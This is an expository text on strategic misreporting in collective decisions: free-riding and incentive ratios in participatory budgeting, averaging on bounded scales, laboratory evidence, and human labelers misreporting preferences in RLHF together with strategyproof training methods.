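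Free-riding works with any number of voters as long as only one does it. If the rule would otherwise settle the second issue by lottery, an honest voter has a 1/n chance of getting their way, so free-riding becomes more valuable as the group grows. But if everyone free-rides, the ballots show no support for the choice that all the voters wanted.

Lackner and colleagues prove that voters can free-ride under every rule in two broad families, except the utilitarian rule. When a group settles issues one after another, a voter who free-rides by opposing an option that is sure to win can end up worse off on later issues, and predicting the effect requires knowing everyone's full preferences. In their simulations, free-riding helped the voter more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant.

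A designer can prevent free-riding under maximin by keeping people out of anything they claim to dislike. In the library example, the liar would then benefit only from the bridge and get 1/3 instead of 1/2. *Fair mixing* proves that with exclusion, no one can gain by lying under maximin. The Nash rule remains open to manipulation even with exclusion. A club can turn away members who said they couldn't attend a meeting, but a town can't easily ban people from a park.

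### Why a lie can at most double utility under the Nash rule

Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash rule's incentive ratio is 2, and that this holds for any concave, non-negative utility functions, not only for approvals. Let p be the division if voter i is honest and q the division after i lies. The argument has four steps:

1. For any alternative division, add up every voter's utility there divided by their utility at p. The total can't exceed n. If it did, moving the budget slightly towards the alternative would raise the Nash product, so p would not be the Nash division.
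2. If voter i dropped out, the rule would choose whatever was best for the other voters' product. Step 1 also applies to the ballots actually cast, and i can lose at most all of their utility. The other n − 1 voters' ratios can therefore rise by at most 1 in total when i drops out, which means that their geometric mean rises by a factor of at most n/(n − 1). Whatever i reports, the others therefore keep at least a fraction (n − 1)/n of the geometric mean they would have without i.
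3. The others can't do better at p than they would without i. Their geometric mean therefore falls by at most a fraction 1/n between p and q. Since an average is never below the geometric mean, their ratios at q add up to at least (n − 1)²/n.
4. By step 1, all the ratios together come to at most n. This leaves at most n − (n − 1)²/n = 2 − 1/n for voter i.

Aziz and colleagues use a slightly looser estimate in the second step and state the limit as 2. The exact limit, 2 − 1/n, is the same as in a Fisher market where all buyers have equal budgets.

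The proof extends to groups, and Aziz and colleagues show that no group can more than double every member's utility by lying. The steps above also limit the average factor by which lying multiplies the members' utilities to 2 minus the group's share of the electorate, so the average for a group containing half the voters can't exceed 1.5. A single member can still gain far more if the others give up some of their own utility. Suppose ten people out of a thousand each want a different project that nobody else supports. If nine of them vote for the tenth person's project, its share of the budget rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the nine get nothing.

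### One ballot that redirects half the budget

An example that comes close to the limit needs many voters and many projects. The construction by Aziz and colleagues has one large project and several small ones. A few voters each approve of the large project and one small project, which is different for each of them. Of the other voters, slightly more than half approve of only the large project, and the rest approve of all the small ones.

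With honest ballots, the Nash rule gives about half the money to the large project and splits the rest evenly among the small ones. Little more than half the money therefore goes to projects liked by a voter who likes only the large project and the first small one. If this voter approves only the first small project on the ballot, the rule gives that project all the money for small projects. Voters who approve every small project lose nothing, and the misreporting voter now likes everything the town funds.

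| Voters | Projects | Liar's utility if honest | Utility with the lie | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 211 | 11 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 991 | 23 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.88 |

Unlike the free-rider in the library example, this voter gains a large part of the budget, and the gain rises with the number of voters. A single ballot has this much influence because hundreds of voters don't care how the town divides the money among the small projects.

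The same example shows that every rule with average fair share, one of the Nash rule's attractions, has an incentive ratio of at least 2. Average fair share requires that if the members of a group all approve of some common project, their average utility is at least the group's share of the electorate. With honest ballots, the rule must therefore reserve nearly half the budget for the small projects. After the lie, it must put the whole budget into the large project and the liar's small one.

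Aziz and colleagues prove the same for any rule that maximizes a sum of strictly concave functions of the voters' utilities. The utilitarian rule has a ratio of 1, but the ratio is at least 2 even for rules extremely close to it, such as maximizing the sum of utilities raised to the power 0.99. In an example with 18 voters, a voter who gets half the budget by being honest can get at least 90 percent by hiding their support for one project. All the voters' projects are equally popular before the lie, so even a slight preference for equality decides the outcome.

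A third result covers efficient rules that satisfy a weaker condition, group fair share. This condition requires the projects that a group's members approve of to receive, together, at least the group's proportional share of the budget. The result also assumes that the rule treats voters alike, treats projects alike and ignores unfunded projects. These results leave open whether a less conventional fair and efficient rule could do better than 2.

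A designer can lower the ratio by giving up efficiency. If the town divides only 1/(m + 1) of the budget by the Nash rule and splits the rest equally among all m projects, the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.33. With ten projects, however, the votes would affect only 9 percent of the money.

Fairness alone doesn't ensure a low ratio. The maximum payment rule also gives each voter control of 1/n of the budget. It finds the project with the most approvals, assigns it the money of everyone who approves of it, removes those voters and repeats. Aziz and colleagues describe an election in which almost half the voters want only project A, almost half approve of both B and C, three approve of A and B, and two want only C. B has the most approvals and gets its supporters' money, which leaves C with 2/n. If one of the two voters who want only C also approves of A, then A ties with B and wins the tie. The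 voters who approve of both B and C remain, and their money goes to C.

This lie raises the share of the budget that goes to the liar's favourite project from 20 to 40 percent with 10 voters, from 2 to 49 percent with 100, and from 0.2 to 49.9 percent with 1,000. The incentive ratio therefore grows in proportion to n. It also does so under the fair utilitarian rule, which gradually gives more weight to voters whose projects have not yet received any money.

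### Simulated elections with 10 to 100 voters

Aziz and colleagues also measured how much voters could gain in less contrived elections, with ten projects and between 10 and 100 voters. For each number of voters, they generated 1,000 sets of ballots in each of three ways. In the first, every voter approves of each project with a probability of 30 percent. In the second, voters and projects have random positions in space, and voters approve of nearby projects. In the third, voters' rankings are noisy versions of a common ranking, and each voter approves of a random number of projects from the top of their own ranking.

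For each election, they tried every possible false ballot for every voter and recorded the largest factor by which any voter could gain. The figures therefore describe the voter who could gain the most, assuming that voter knows everyone else's ballot. The table shows how the average factor changed as the number of voters rose from 10 to 100.

| Rule | Independent approvals | Positions in space | Common ranking |
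|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.20 to 1.12 | 1.15 to 1.18 | 1.18 to 1.11 |
| Maximin | 1.64 to 1.74 | 1.50 to 1.74 | 1.50 to 1.73 |
| Fair utilitarian | 1.06 to 1.17 | 1.05 to 1.14 | 1.03 to 1.10 |
| Maximum payment | 1.31 to 2.52 | 1.22 to 1.79 | 1.15 to 1.29 |

With 100 voters, at least one voter could gain by lying in every election under the Nash rule, and in at least 97 percent of elections under maximin. But the best lie under the Nash rule usually added less than a fifth to the liar's utility, and in no simulation did it multiply that utility by more than 1.64. Under the maximum payment rule, one voter could multiply their utility by 37. The fair utilitarian rule did about as well as the Nash rule on average, despite its much worse theoretical limit. Its bad cases were rare but more severe.

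The Nash rule's average factor fell slowly in two of the three models as the number of voters rose. In the spatial model, it rose to 1.20 and then fell to 1.18. A larger electorate also contains more people who might be well placed to lie, so a typical voter's gain may fall faster than these maximum figures suggest.

Under maximin, the average factor for independent approvals rose to 1.86 with 30 to 50 voters and then fell to 1.74. With 100 voters, there is about a 3 percent chance that each of the ten projects has a supporter who approves of nothing else, which matches the 3 percent of elections in which nobody could gain. With 1,000 voters, that chance would be over 99.99 percent, so lying would almost never help, but maximin would almost always split the budget equally. Reaching that point takes more voters when some projects are unpopular, because few people approve only of an unpopular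 project.

### Why the limit of two doesn't cover false fallbacks

The limit of 2 doesn't apply to the DNA-screening example, where a laboratory among a thousand parties multiplied its utility by about 500 under the Nash rule by claiming a fallback of 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover that lie because the reported utility isn't concave.

Suppose one voter wants project B, the other 999 want project A, and the ballot accepts any utility function. The first voter claims a utility of 0.5 for spending everything on B and 0 for any division that gives B half the budget or less. This claimed utility is not concave, because a concave function would give an even split at least 0.25, the average of its values for spending everything on A and everything on B.

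The proof needs concavity because concavity limits how quickly a voter's reported utility can fall as the budget changes. If that utility is concave and never negative, moving the budget 1 percent of the way towards any other division lowers it by at most 1 percent. With the false fallback, the Nash rule gives B 50.05 percent of the budget, and moving a thousandth of the way towards spending everything on A reduces the voter's reported surplus to zero. A voter who can report such a steep loss has far more influence than the second step of the proof allows.

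An approval ballot prevents this lie because voters can't state a minimum on it, but it also prevents honest voters from saying that half a bridge would be useless to them. If the ballot adds a place to state minimums, the guarantee no longer holds, even if most voters leave it blank.

### Adding noise in large electorates

A single ballot can sometimes redirect a large part of the budget under the Nash rule, so a designer may want a limit on the gain from misreporting that holds for every set of ballots. Fain and colleagues give two examples that show why a large electorate alone doesn't guarantee such a limit. In both, voters report how much they value each of two projects.

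In the first example, one voter values the projects at 1/3 and 2/3, and everyone else wants only the first. With honest reports, the Nash rule spends everything on the first project. If the voter claims to want only the second, their utility rises by 1/(3n) with n voters, or about 0.17 with two voters and 0.0003 with a thousand. In the second example, one voter values the projects at 1/3 and 2/3, another values them at 2/3 and 1/3, and all the others are indifferent. Honest reports lead to an even split. If the first voter claims to want only the second project, that project gets everything and the voter's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3, however many indifferent voters there are. Both examples are consistent with strategy-proofness in the large, since a voter who regards the other ballots as random draws is unlikely to expect all but one of the others to be indifferent.

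To limit the gain in every case, Fain and colleagues make the outcome partly random. Their mechanism reserves at least 1/√n of the budget for each project and scores every possible division x by

score(x) = n − (1/√n) · max Σ uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x),

where the maximum runs over all alternative divisions y. The sum is the one in the first step of the proof above. It equals n at the best division and is larger elsewhere. The mechanism then draws a division at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε·score), so better divisions are more likely.

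The reserved money ensures that no voter's ratio exceeds √n, so one false report can change a score by at most 1. The false report therefore changes the probability of any division by a factor of at most e^(2ε), and the liar's expected utility by at most e^(2ε) − 1. If ε is 0.05, no voter can expect to gain more than about 0.105 by lying, where 1 is the highest possible utility. This limit applies even to a voter who knows every other ballot.

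The noise makes the result too unreliable in a small electorate. With 1,000 voters and ε = 0.05, a division so poor that some alternative would double voters' utilities on average is about a fifth as likely to be chosen as the best one. With a million voters, such a division has practically no chance of being chosen.

Fain and colleagues prove that the draw is very likely to be close to a core allocation when n is large, with an error of order m·ln n/(ε√n) for m projects. With ten projects and ε = 0.05, however, their bound on the error falls below 1, the highest possible utility, only when there are more than about 60 million voters. The mechanism may work well in much smaller electorates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In principle, a designer can make both the error and the incentive to lie approach zero by reducing ε slowly as n grows, for example in proportion to n^(−¼).

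Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, had already shown that a similar random draw, combined with payments, can leave no incentive to lie when the goal is to maximize total utility. Their mechanism generalizes the tax on voters whose reports reverse a decision. Fain and colleagues consider such payments impractical when residents vote on a public budget, so their mechanism uses none and leaves a small incentive to lie.

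## Averaging reports on a bounded scale

Fain and colleagues add noise to limit how much any one ballot can move a budget. Averaging reports on a scale with fixed ends limits each person's influence without noise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, mention paper reviews, student evaluations of teaching and engineering risk assessments among the uses of averaging. When n people each name a number between 0 and 100, nobody can move the average by more than 100/n, so each person in a large group gains almost nothing by exaggerating. But if everyone exaggerates, the average can still be far from what honest reports would give.

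### From 48 to 60

Suppose a town must decide what percentage of a park to leave as woodland. Seventy percent of residents want 60, thirty percent want 20, and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own target. Honest reports average 48. A resident who wants 60 can raise the average by reporting 100, and one who wants 20 can lower it by reporting 0.

| Residents | Most that one resident can raise the average (wants 60) | Most that one resident can lower it (wants 20) | Honest average | Equilibrium average |
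|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 48 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 48 | 60 |

With ten residents, three of those who want 60 can bring the average up to 60 by switching to 100. If a resident who wants 20 then switches to 0, the average drops to 58, and somebody who wants 60 can restore it by adding 20 points to their own report. Once all three residents who want 20 have switched to 0, the other seven might be reporting 100, 100, 100, 80, 80, 80 and 60. Nobody can now gain by changing their report, because seven residents have what they want and the other three can't go below 0.

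Of a thousand residents, 300 falsely report 0 and the other 700 report about 86 on average. If any one of the 300 reported honestly, the average would change by at most 0.04 points, but their false reports together change it by 12 points.

The residents who want 60 win because they have 40 points of room to exaggerate, while the others have only 20. Rausser and colleagues found a similar pattern in a class of games with private information, where players do worse when the ends of the scale are more likely to limit their exaggeration. If the town accepted only reports between 20 and 60, nobody could exaggerate and the average would be 48, but the town would already have to know the targets to set those limits.

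Whether the lies harm the town depends on how harm is measured. They lower the average distance between the result and a resident's target from 16.8 points to 12, but raise the average squared distance from 336 to 480 because a minority ends up very far from its target.

### Why reports go to the ends of the scale

Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists. They measure a party's loss by the squared distance between the average report x̄ and the party's target tᵢ, and define one function of all the reports, called a potential:

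φ = x̄² − (2/n)(t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ).

Party i's loss is x̄² − 2tᵢx̄ + tᵢ². If only party i changes its report, 2tᵢx̄ changes by the same amount as (2/n)tᵢxᵢ, so its loss and φ change by the same amount. At reports that minimize φ, no party can reduce its loss by changing only its own report, because that would reduce φ further. Such reports exist because φ is continuous and the scale has fixed ends. Since φ is also convex, every equilibrium minimizes it.

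People could also arrive at an equilibrium without planning to, because the potential φ falls each time someone improves their own position. Under standard conditions, parties who take turns choosing their best report approach an equilibrium. They need to know the others' current reports, but not what the others want.

A party that reports a number strictly between 0 and 100 could move the average in either direction, so it is content with its report only if the average equals its target. If all the targets differ, the average can equal at most one of them, so at most one party reports anything other than 0 or 100.

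In the town, several residents can report intermediate numbers because they share a target. Suppose instead that the ten targets are 19, 20, 21 and every whole number from 57 to 63. Honest reports still average 48. In equilibrium, the four residents with targets up to 57 report 0, the five with targets of 59 or more report 100, and the resident who wants 58 reports 80, bringing the average to 58.

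Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give the equilibrium average as the median of the n targets and the n − 1 points that divide the scale into n equal parts (10, 20, …, 90 for ten residents). Uniform Phantom, the strategy-proof rule from the DNA-screening example, gives the same outcome when everyone reports honestly. At this equilibrium, no group can change its reports together in a way that benefits all its members.

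Renault and Trannoy also bound how far lying can shift the average in large groups. If the targets average 50, the equilibrium lies between about 29 and 71, so the shift is at most about 21 points. The shift comes close to this limit if 71 percent of people want 71 and the rest want 0. The bounds allow the largest shift, 25 points, when the targets average 25 or 75. For example, if half the people want 50 and the rest want 0, honest reports average 25 but the equilibrium is 50. As with the lone laboratory in the DNA-screening example, a capped scale limits what one party can do, but here many parties can each shift the average slightly in the same direction.

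### When parties don't know one another's targets

In a second model, Li and colleagues assume that each party knows its own target but only the probability distribution of the others' targets. If the targets are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, there is one equilibrium, in which a party reports 0 if its target is at most 50(1 − 1/n) and 100 if its target is at least 50(1 + 1/n). Between these cutoffs, each extra point in the target adds n points to the report. With ten parties, the cutoffs are 45 and 55, and a party with a target of 52 reports 70.

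With n parties, the probability that a party reports an extreme is 1 − 1/n, which is 50 percent with two parties, 90 percent with ten and 99.9 percent with a thousand. The lies grow with the number of parties because each party has to change its report by n points to move the average by one.

In this symmetric population, the lies mostly cancel. The expected average is 50 whether or not people lie, but lying raises the standard deviation of the average from about 9 points to 15 with ten parties, and from 0.9 to 1.6 with a thousand. The lies don't cancel in a lopsided population like the town's. Renault and Trannoy report that as a group grows, the outcome converges to the same point whether or not people know one another's targets.

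### When a tiny gain is worth a lie

Averaging does very well by criteria that measure only how much one party can gain by misreporting. *Threshold Strategy-Proofness* (Peters, Ehlers and Storcken, 2004) proves that an anonymous rule limits this gain in large groups exactly when each party's influence goes to zero. With at least five parties, the mean is the only anonymous rule that respects unanimity and meets a particular version of this standard. Yet averaging can still lead nearly every party to report one end of the scale or the other.

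The equilibrium assumes that people will lie for any gain, however small. Suppose instead that telling a lie of any size bothers a resident as much as a 0.1-point change in the outcome. With ten residents, lying is still worthwhile and the outcome is about 60. With 300, it is worthwhile only for those who want 60, because reporting 100 raises the average by 0.13, while reporting 0 lowers it by only 0.07. The outcome is still about 60, and only 90 people need to lie to produce it. Above 400 residents, lying isn't worthwhile for anyone, and the outcome drops to 48.

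Even a slight dislike of lying can therefore protect a large group, if the dislike doesn't fade as the gain from lying shrinks. In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato cite an argument by Carroll that most voters will be sincere if they expect to gain too little from voting strategically. They also mention a weaker assumption, partial honesty, under which people prefer the truth only when lying wouldn't get them a better outcome. Partial honesty does little to prevent lying under averaging, because almost every lie slightly improves the outcome for the liar.

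People may also lie to benefit others. A resident who wants 60 can move the average 4 points closer to what seven people want in the small town, or 0.04 points closer to what 700 people want in the large one. The total benefit is 28 points either way. For a resident who cares about everyone who shares their view, a larger population doesn't weaken the motive.

A coarse scale can make honest reporting stable, but mainly in small groups. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) gives an example that amounts to averaging two reports.

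In one example, two people each report a number and the outcome is the average. One wants the average to be 40 and the other wants 50. If they can report any number from 0 to 100, the only equilibrium is for the first to report 0 and the second 100. If each can report only 0, 100 or their true target, honesty is also an equilibrium, because a lie by either person would overshoot and leave the average further from that person's target. With five people at each target, one person who wants 50 can move the average from 45 to exactly 50 by reporting 100, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

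Núñez and Pivato propose random checks for large electorates. With a small probability, the rule ignores the vote, picks one voter and two options at random, and chooses whichever of the two that voter ranked higher. A voter who lies then risks getting a worse outcome. If voters believe that near-ties are rare enough, this risk outweighs the chance that a lie will change the result, even when checks are very unlikely.

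A similar check works poorly when the average can take any value. Suppose that with probability q the town adopts the report of one of its n residents, chosen at random, instead of the average. Someone who reports 100 instead of 60 expects to lose 40q/n from the random choice and to gain 40(1 − q)/n from the average. Both amounts are proportional to 1/n, so the town would have to choose at random at least half the time to deter exaggeration, however many people live there.

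### What people do when their votes are averaged

*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with groups of 21 people. Each participant received a position between 0 and 20, named a number in that range, and earned more the closer the group's average was to their position. When participants knew how the positions were distributed, 44.4 percent of choices were at the extreme that theory predicts, and 8.9 percent were honest. Participants near the centre chose the extreme 23 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those near the ends.

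These participants exaggerated even though it earned them very little money. A participant assigned position 15 who reported 20 moved the average by about 0.24, which raised their payoff by less than 2 percent if the average was near 10. But the experimenters assigned the positions at random, so participants had little personal reason to report them truthfully.

Experience seems to make people less honest. In Puppe and Rollmann's *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (2021), groups of five divided a budget among three projects.

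Under averaging, 5.7 percent of votes were honest. When participants didn't know what the others wanted, the honest share fell from 21 percent in the first round to 2.3 percent in the fifth. About 36 percent of all votes matched the predicted equilibrium vote exactly.

Other evidence suggests less misreporting. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran the first experiment on averaging. According to Renault and Trannoy, participants did not misreport strongly, and outcomes fell between those predicted for honest and for strategic reporting.

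Renault and Trannoy also describe a French training tax that raised about €2 billion in 2011. Firms had to pay it but could choose which schools and training programmes received their money, so the overall split was the average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much tax each paid. Firms, especially small ones, typically gave everything to one institution. This fits the prediction that parties with less weight exaggerate more, but small firms may also not have bothered to split a small payment.

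The laboratory groups had 5 or 21 members, so the results don't show whether people would still exaggerate in a group of a thousand, where exaggerating would gain them far less.

### Utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism, the rule that Dhillon and Mertens derived from axioms, also adds up reports on a bounded scale, from 0 for each party's worst option to 1 for its best.

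Suppose 60 percent of parties value option A at 1, a compromise C at 0.7 and option B at 0, while the rest value B at 1, C at 0.7 and A at 0. With ten honest parties, C wins with a total of 7, against 6 for A and 4 for B. If two of A's supporters rate C at 0, C's total drops to 5.6 and A wins. With a thousand parties, 143 of A's supporters would have to lie this way. One party lying alone doesn't change the outcome with ten parties or a thousand, so honesty is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for all of A's supporters to lie, because they all prefer A to C. The average true utility is then 0.6 instead of 0.7.

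Núñez and Pivato extend their random checks to rules of this kind. The checks suit this example better than they suit the town's average, because one report among a thousand is very unlikely to change whether A or C is chosen.

When parties divide private goods under this rule, a single party can get nearly everything by lying. Suppose n parties divide a hectare of land that each values in proportion to its area. If all are honest, every division has the same total utility, and the rule might break the tie by dividing the land equally. If one party claims that 0.99 hectares would satisfy it completely, its reported utility rises slightly faster with area than anyone else's up to that point, so it gets 0.99 hectares. Honesty would have given it 0.5 hectares with two parties, 0.1 with ten and 0.001 with a thousand.

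The others can protect themselves by claiming to be fully satisfied with 1/n of a hectare, which makes their reported utilities rise n times as fast up to that amount. A liar who may report only risk aversion or risk neutrality can't outbid them for more than 1/n, because the liar's reported utility would have to rise at least as fast over a larger area and would exceed the maximum of 1. If everyone makes this claim, everyone gets an equal share.

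In 2001, Sobel proved that a counterpart of the earlier result about the Nash rule and equal-income markets holds for this rule, with n parties and several goods. Suppose nobody in such a market could plan to buy more of a good than exists. Any allocation the market would then produce from the true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game. Sobel also gives conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes when parties don't randomize their reports. With private goods, the parties' lies can therefore offset one another at any n, even though a lone liar's gain rises with n.

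### The median and what it gives up

The town could choose the median report instead of the average. If preferences are single-peaked, this rule is strategy-proof for the same reason that Uniform Phantom is. Single-peaked means that each resident has a favourite outcome and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction.

Hervé Moulin characterized the alternatives in 1980. His theorem, as restated in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021), is that a rule is strategy-proof and treats all voters alike exactly when it selects the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers. Placing half of the fixed numbers at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes that, with an odd number of voters, the ordinary median would beat every other outcome in a majority vote.

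The table shows what happens in a large town when the share of residents who want 60 changes and the rest want 20.

| Share who want 60 | Average, honest | Average, equilibrium | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| 51% | 40.4 | 51 | 60 |
| 49% | 39.6 | 49 | 20 |
| 30% | 32 | 30 | 20 |

Under the median, a narrow majority gets everything it wants, so a small change in opinion can move the outcome by 40 points. The average changes gradually with the sizes of the two groups, even when reports are strategic.

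The median also ignores how far apart people are. If the 49 percent who want 20 in the second row wanted 0 instead, the median would stay at 60, while the honest average would fall from 40.4 to 30.6. But the equilibrium average would stay at 51, because these residents already report 0. A developer who trains a language model on the median of rewards learned from different people loses the same information.

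Uniform Phantom gives the outcomes in the equilibrium column when everyone reports honestly. This protects people who wouldn't lie. Under averaging, if the 49 percent honestly reported 20 while the majority exaggerated, the outcome would be 60 instead of 51.

The median is harder to use when a group divides a budget among three or more projects. Puppe and Rollmann give an example in which three voters each split the budget equally between two of three projects, and each leaves out a different one. The median for every project is half the budget, so the medians add up to 150 percent. Scaling the medians to fit the budget can let voters gain by misreporting. In another example, a voter who wants to divide 100 units as 20, 20 and 60 gets 12.5, 12.5 and 75 by reporting honestly, but gets the desired division by reporting 35, 35 and 30.

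No laboratory participant who could have gained from such a lie found it. But only 19 percent of votes under the scaled median were honest, partly because many participants could misreport without affecting the outcome. Average payoffs were still about 18 percent higher than under averaging.

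## Training a language model on labels from people who want to steer it

People who help train a language model usually see a prompt with two possible responses and choose the one they prefer. They seldom name a number or report a utility function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses many such choices, or labels, to fit a reward model, which scores responses. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, which results in a policy that determines how the model responds to each prompt. All users get the same policy, so a labeler who wants a different one may have a reason to label falsely.

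A choice between two responses seems to leave no room for exaggeration. But reward models usually assume that people are somewhat inconsistent, and less so when they care more:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the labeler's reward from a response. A labeler whose rewards differ by 1 chooses the better response 73 percent of the time, and one whose rewards differ by 4 chooses it 98 percent of the time. Someone with a mild preference can therefore pass for someone with a strong one by choosing the same way every time.

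### How one labeler can override the others

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies n labelers who each label m comparisons. (In the paper, k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons.) Every response has a list of features, such as its length or formality, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. The developer knows the features but has to infer each labeler's weights. A labeler who lies picks false weights and labels every comparison as a person with those weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility.

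The examples assume so many labels that the developer recovers the reported weights exactly. In one, with invented names and features, Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about detail, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 for both features, while B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for detail. If both people are honest, A has a total utility of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model gives A. If Ana claims to dislike detail as much as she likes humour, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and the model gives B instead, which raises Ana's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

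A labeler can also greatly reduce the others' utility for a tiny gain by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Suppose labelers can report weights of up to 9. Nine of ten labelers value accuracy with a weight of 1, and the tenth cares only about mentions of a certain brand. Response A is accurate. Response B is inaccurate and written in verse, which no labeler cares about, but it contains a hint of the brand that is worth 0.01 to the tenth labeler. If the tenth labeler claims a weight of 9 on verse, and B scores very slightly higher for verse than A does for accuracy, the model gives B. The labelers' total utility falls from about 9 to 0.01.

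Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to prove that one strategic labeler can make a welfare-maximizing method almost arbitrarily bad, whatever the number of labelers. But the proof requires the other labelers to care less about accuracy as the group grows, because their weights on accuracy add up to the largest weight that one labeler can claim. With a cap of 9 and a thousand labelers, each of the others can give accuracy a weight of only 0.009. If they all kept a weight of 1, about 100 of the thousand would have to tell the lie.

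The proof also sums utilities, although the developer's stated goal is the average. The average loss in this example is 0.9 with ten labelers and 0.009 with a thousand. Because each report is capped, the average harm a single liar can do falls as 1/n.

Maximin training doesn't have this protection. MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible. Suppose Ben now gives humour and detail a weight of 0.5 each. Response A is worth 0.5 to both labelers, and B is worth 0.75 to Ana and 0.375 to Ben, so maximin chooses A. If Ana again claims to dislike detail, A appears worthless to her and maximin chooses B. A model that can randomize would give B 57 percent of the time, which would still raise Ana's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.64. Adding a thousand more labelers like Ben wouldn't change these results, because maximin depends only on the smallest reported utility.

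### The cost of ruling out every lie

A developer might prefer a training method under which labelers never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves only 1/n of the best policy's total utility, where n is the number of labelers, so the worst case gets worse as labelers are added.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. If voters may rank the candidates in any order, and at least three candidates can win, the only strategy-proof voting rules without lotteries are dictatorships. The argument has four steps:

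1. Turn an election into a labeling problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a response with a feature of its own. Each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0.
2. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule. By the theorem, it must either always follow the same labeler or never choose more than two of the responses.
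3. If it always follows one labeler, suppose that this labeler's favourite is nearly worthless to the others, and that their second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method achieves a total utility of about 1 when nearly n was possible.
4. If it never chooses more than two responses, suppose that everybody considers both of them nearly worthless.

Lotteries don't avoid the problem. Suppose each of n labelers has a different favourite, but all share a second choice they value almost as much. Following a labeler at random gives a total utility of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost n. A rule could also choose at random among fixed pairs of responses, but with enough responses, those pairs will seldom include the shared second choice.

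Adding labelers makes this worst case worse, because a larger group can lose more when the model misses a compromise. However, the proof assumes that labelers might rank the responses in any order, so a method can do better if preferences or policies have more structure.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making responses more formal without making them longer. The best policy for any list of weights then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative weight, so it depends only on the signs of the weights.

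Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes its name from maximum likelihood estimates, the weights under which a labeler's choices would have been most likely. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that person's own labels.
2. Around each estimate, form a confidence set of weights that are also reasonably consistent with the labels. The set shrinks as m grows.
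3. Take one list of weights from each labeler's set and compute the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the reward it would earn under whichever possible median is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the rule would amount to a majority vote on each feature. It would then be strategy-proof for the same reason that the median is when preferences are single-peaked.

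This protection depends on the features being independent. Suppose a third labeler, Carl, joins Ana, who again cares only about humour, and Ben, who again cares only about detail. Carl gives humour a weight of 3 and detail a weight of 1.2. The model can give only response A or response B, and B has more humour but less detail. The median weight is 1 for each feature, so the model gives A. But if Ana claims a weight of 4 on humour, the median for humour rises to 3 and the model gives B.

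When the number of labels is limited, a labeler can benefit from lying even if the features are independent. A labeler with a mild preference who answers honestly may, by chance, look indifferent or even opposed. They can make sure the developer gets the sign of that preference right by choosing more consistently than it implies.

### What more labelers and more labels do

For a labeler i, Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the gain from lying to

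constant × κᵢ × √((d + ln(n/δ)) / m),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the number of features, and κᵢ is large if the comparisons shown to the labeler reveal little about some of the policies that the developer might choose. It depends on which comparisons the labeler sees and not on how they label them.

Quadrupling the labels per person halves this limit if κᵢ doesn't change, but adding labelers raises it slightly. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, going from ten labelers to a thousand raises the limit by about 11 percent, while collecting 100 times as many labels per person cuts it to a tenth. The limit's constant contains a factor of about 5 if rewards can't exceed 1 in size, but about 8,100 if they can reach 9. The factor grows because labelers with very strong preferences nearly always choose the same way, so their labels give little information about how strong those preferences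 are.

A separate bound covers the quality of the policy. If everyone is honest, average utility falls short of the best possible by at most

constant × √(d ln(n/δ) / n) + constant × c × n√((d + ln(n/δ)) / m),

where c measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if the labelers use any strategy that is never worse for them than another, whatever the others do.

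The term with n in the denominator is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The term with m in the denominator comes from errors in estimating the weights. It grows in proportion to n, so as labelers are added, it shrinks only if the number of labels per person grows faster than n². With ten times as many labelers, each must provide a hundred times as many labels to keep this term constant, which is a thousand times as many in total. If the developer can collect a million labels in total, the bound is lowest with only about 18 labelers, assuming every constant is 1 and ignoring the logarithms.

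That figure isn't reliable advice for a developer, because the extra factor of n may come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The proof adds up the errors for all the labelers, but the median for a feature can't move further than the largest individual error. The factor also stays in the bound when all the labelers want the same thing, even though extra labelers should help in that case. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(d/m), which leaves a large gap between the two bounds.

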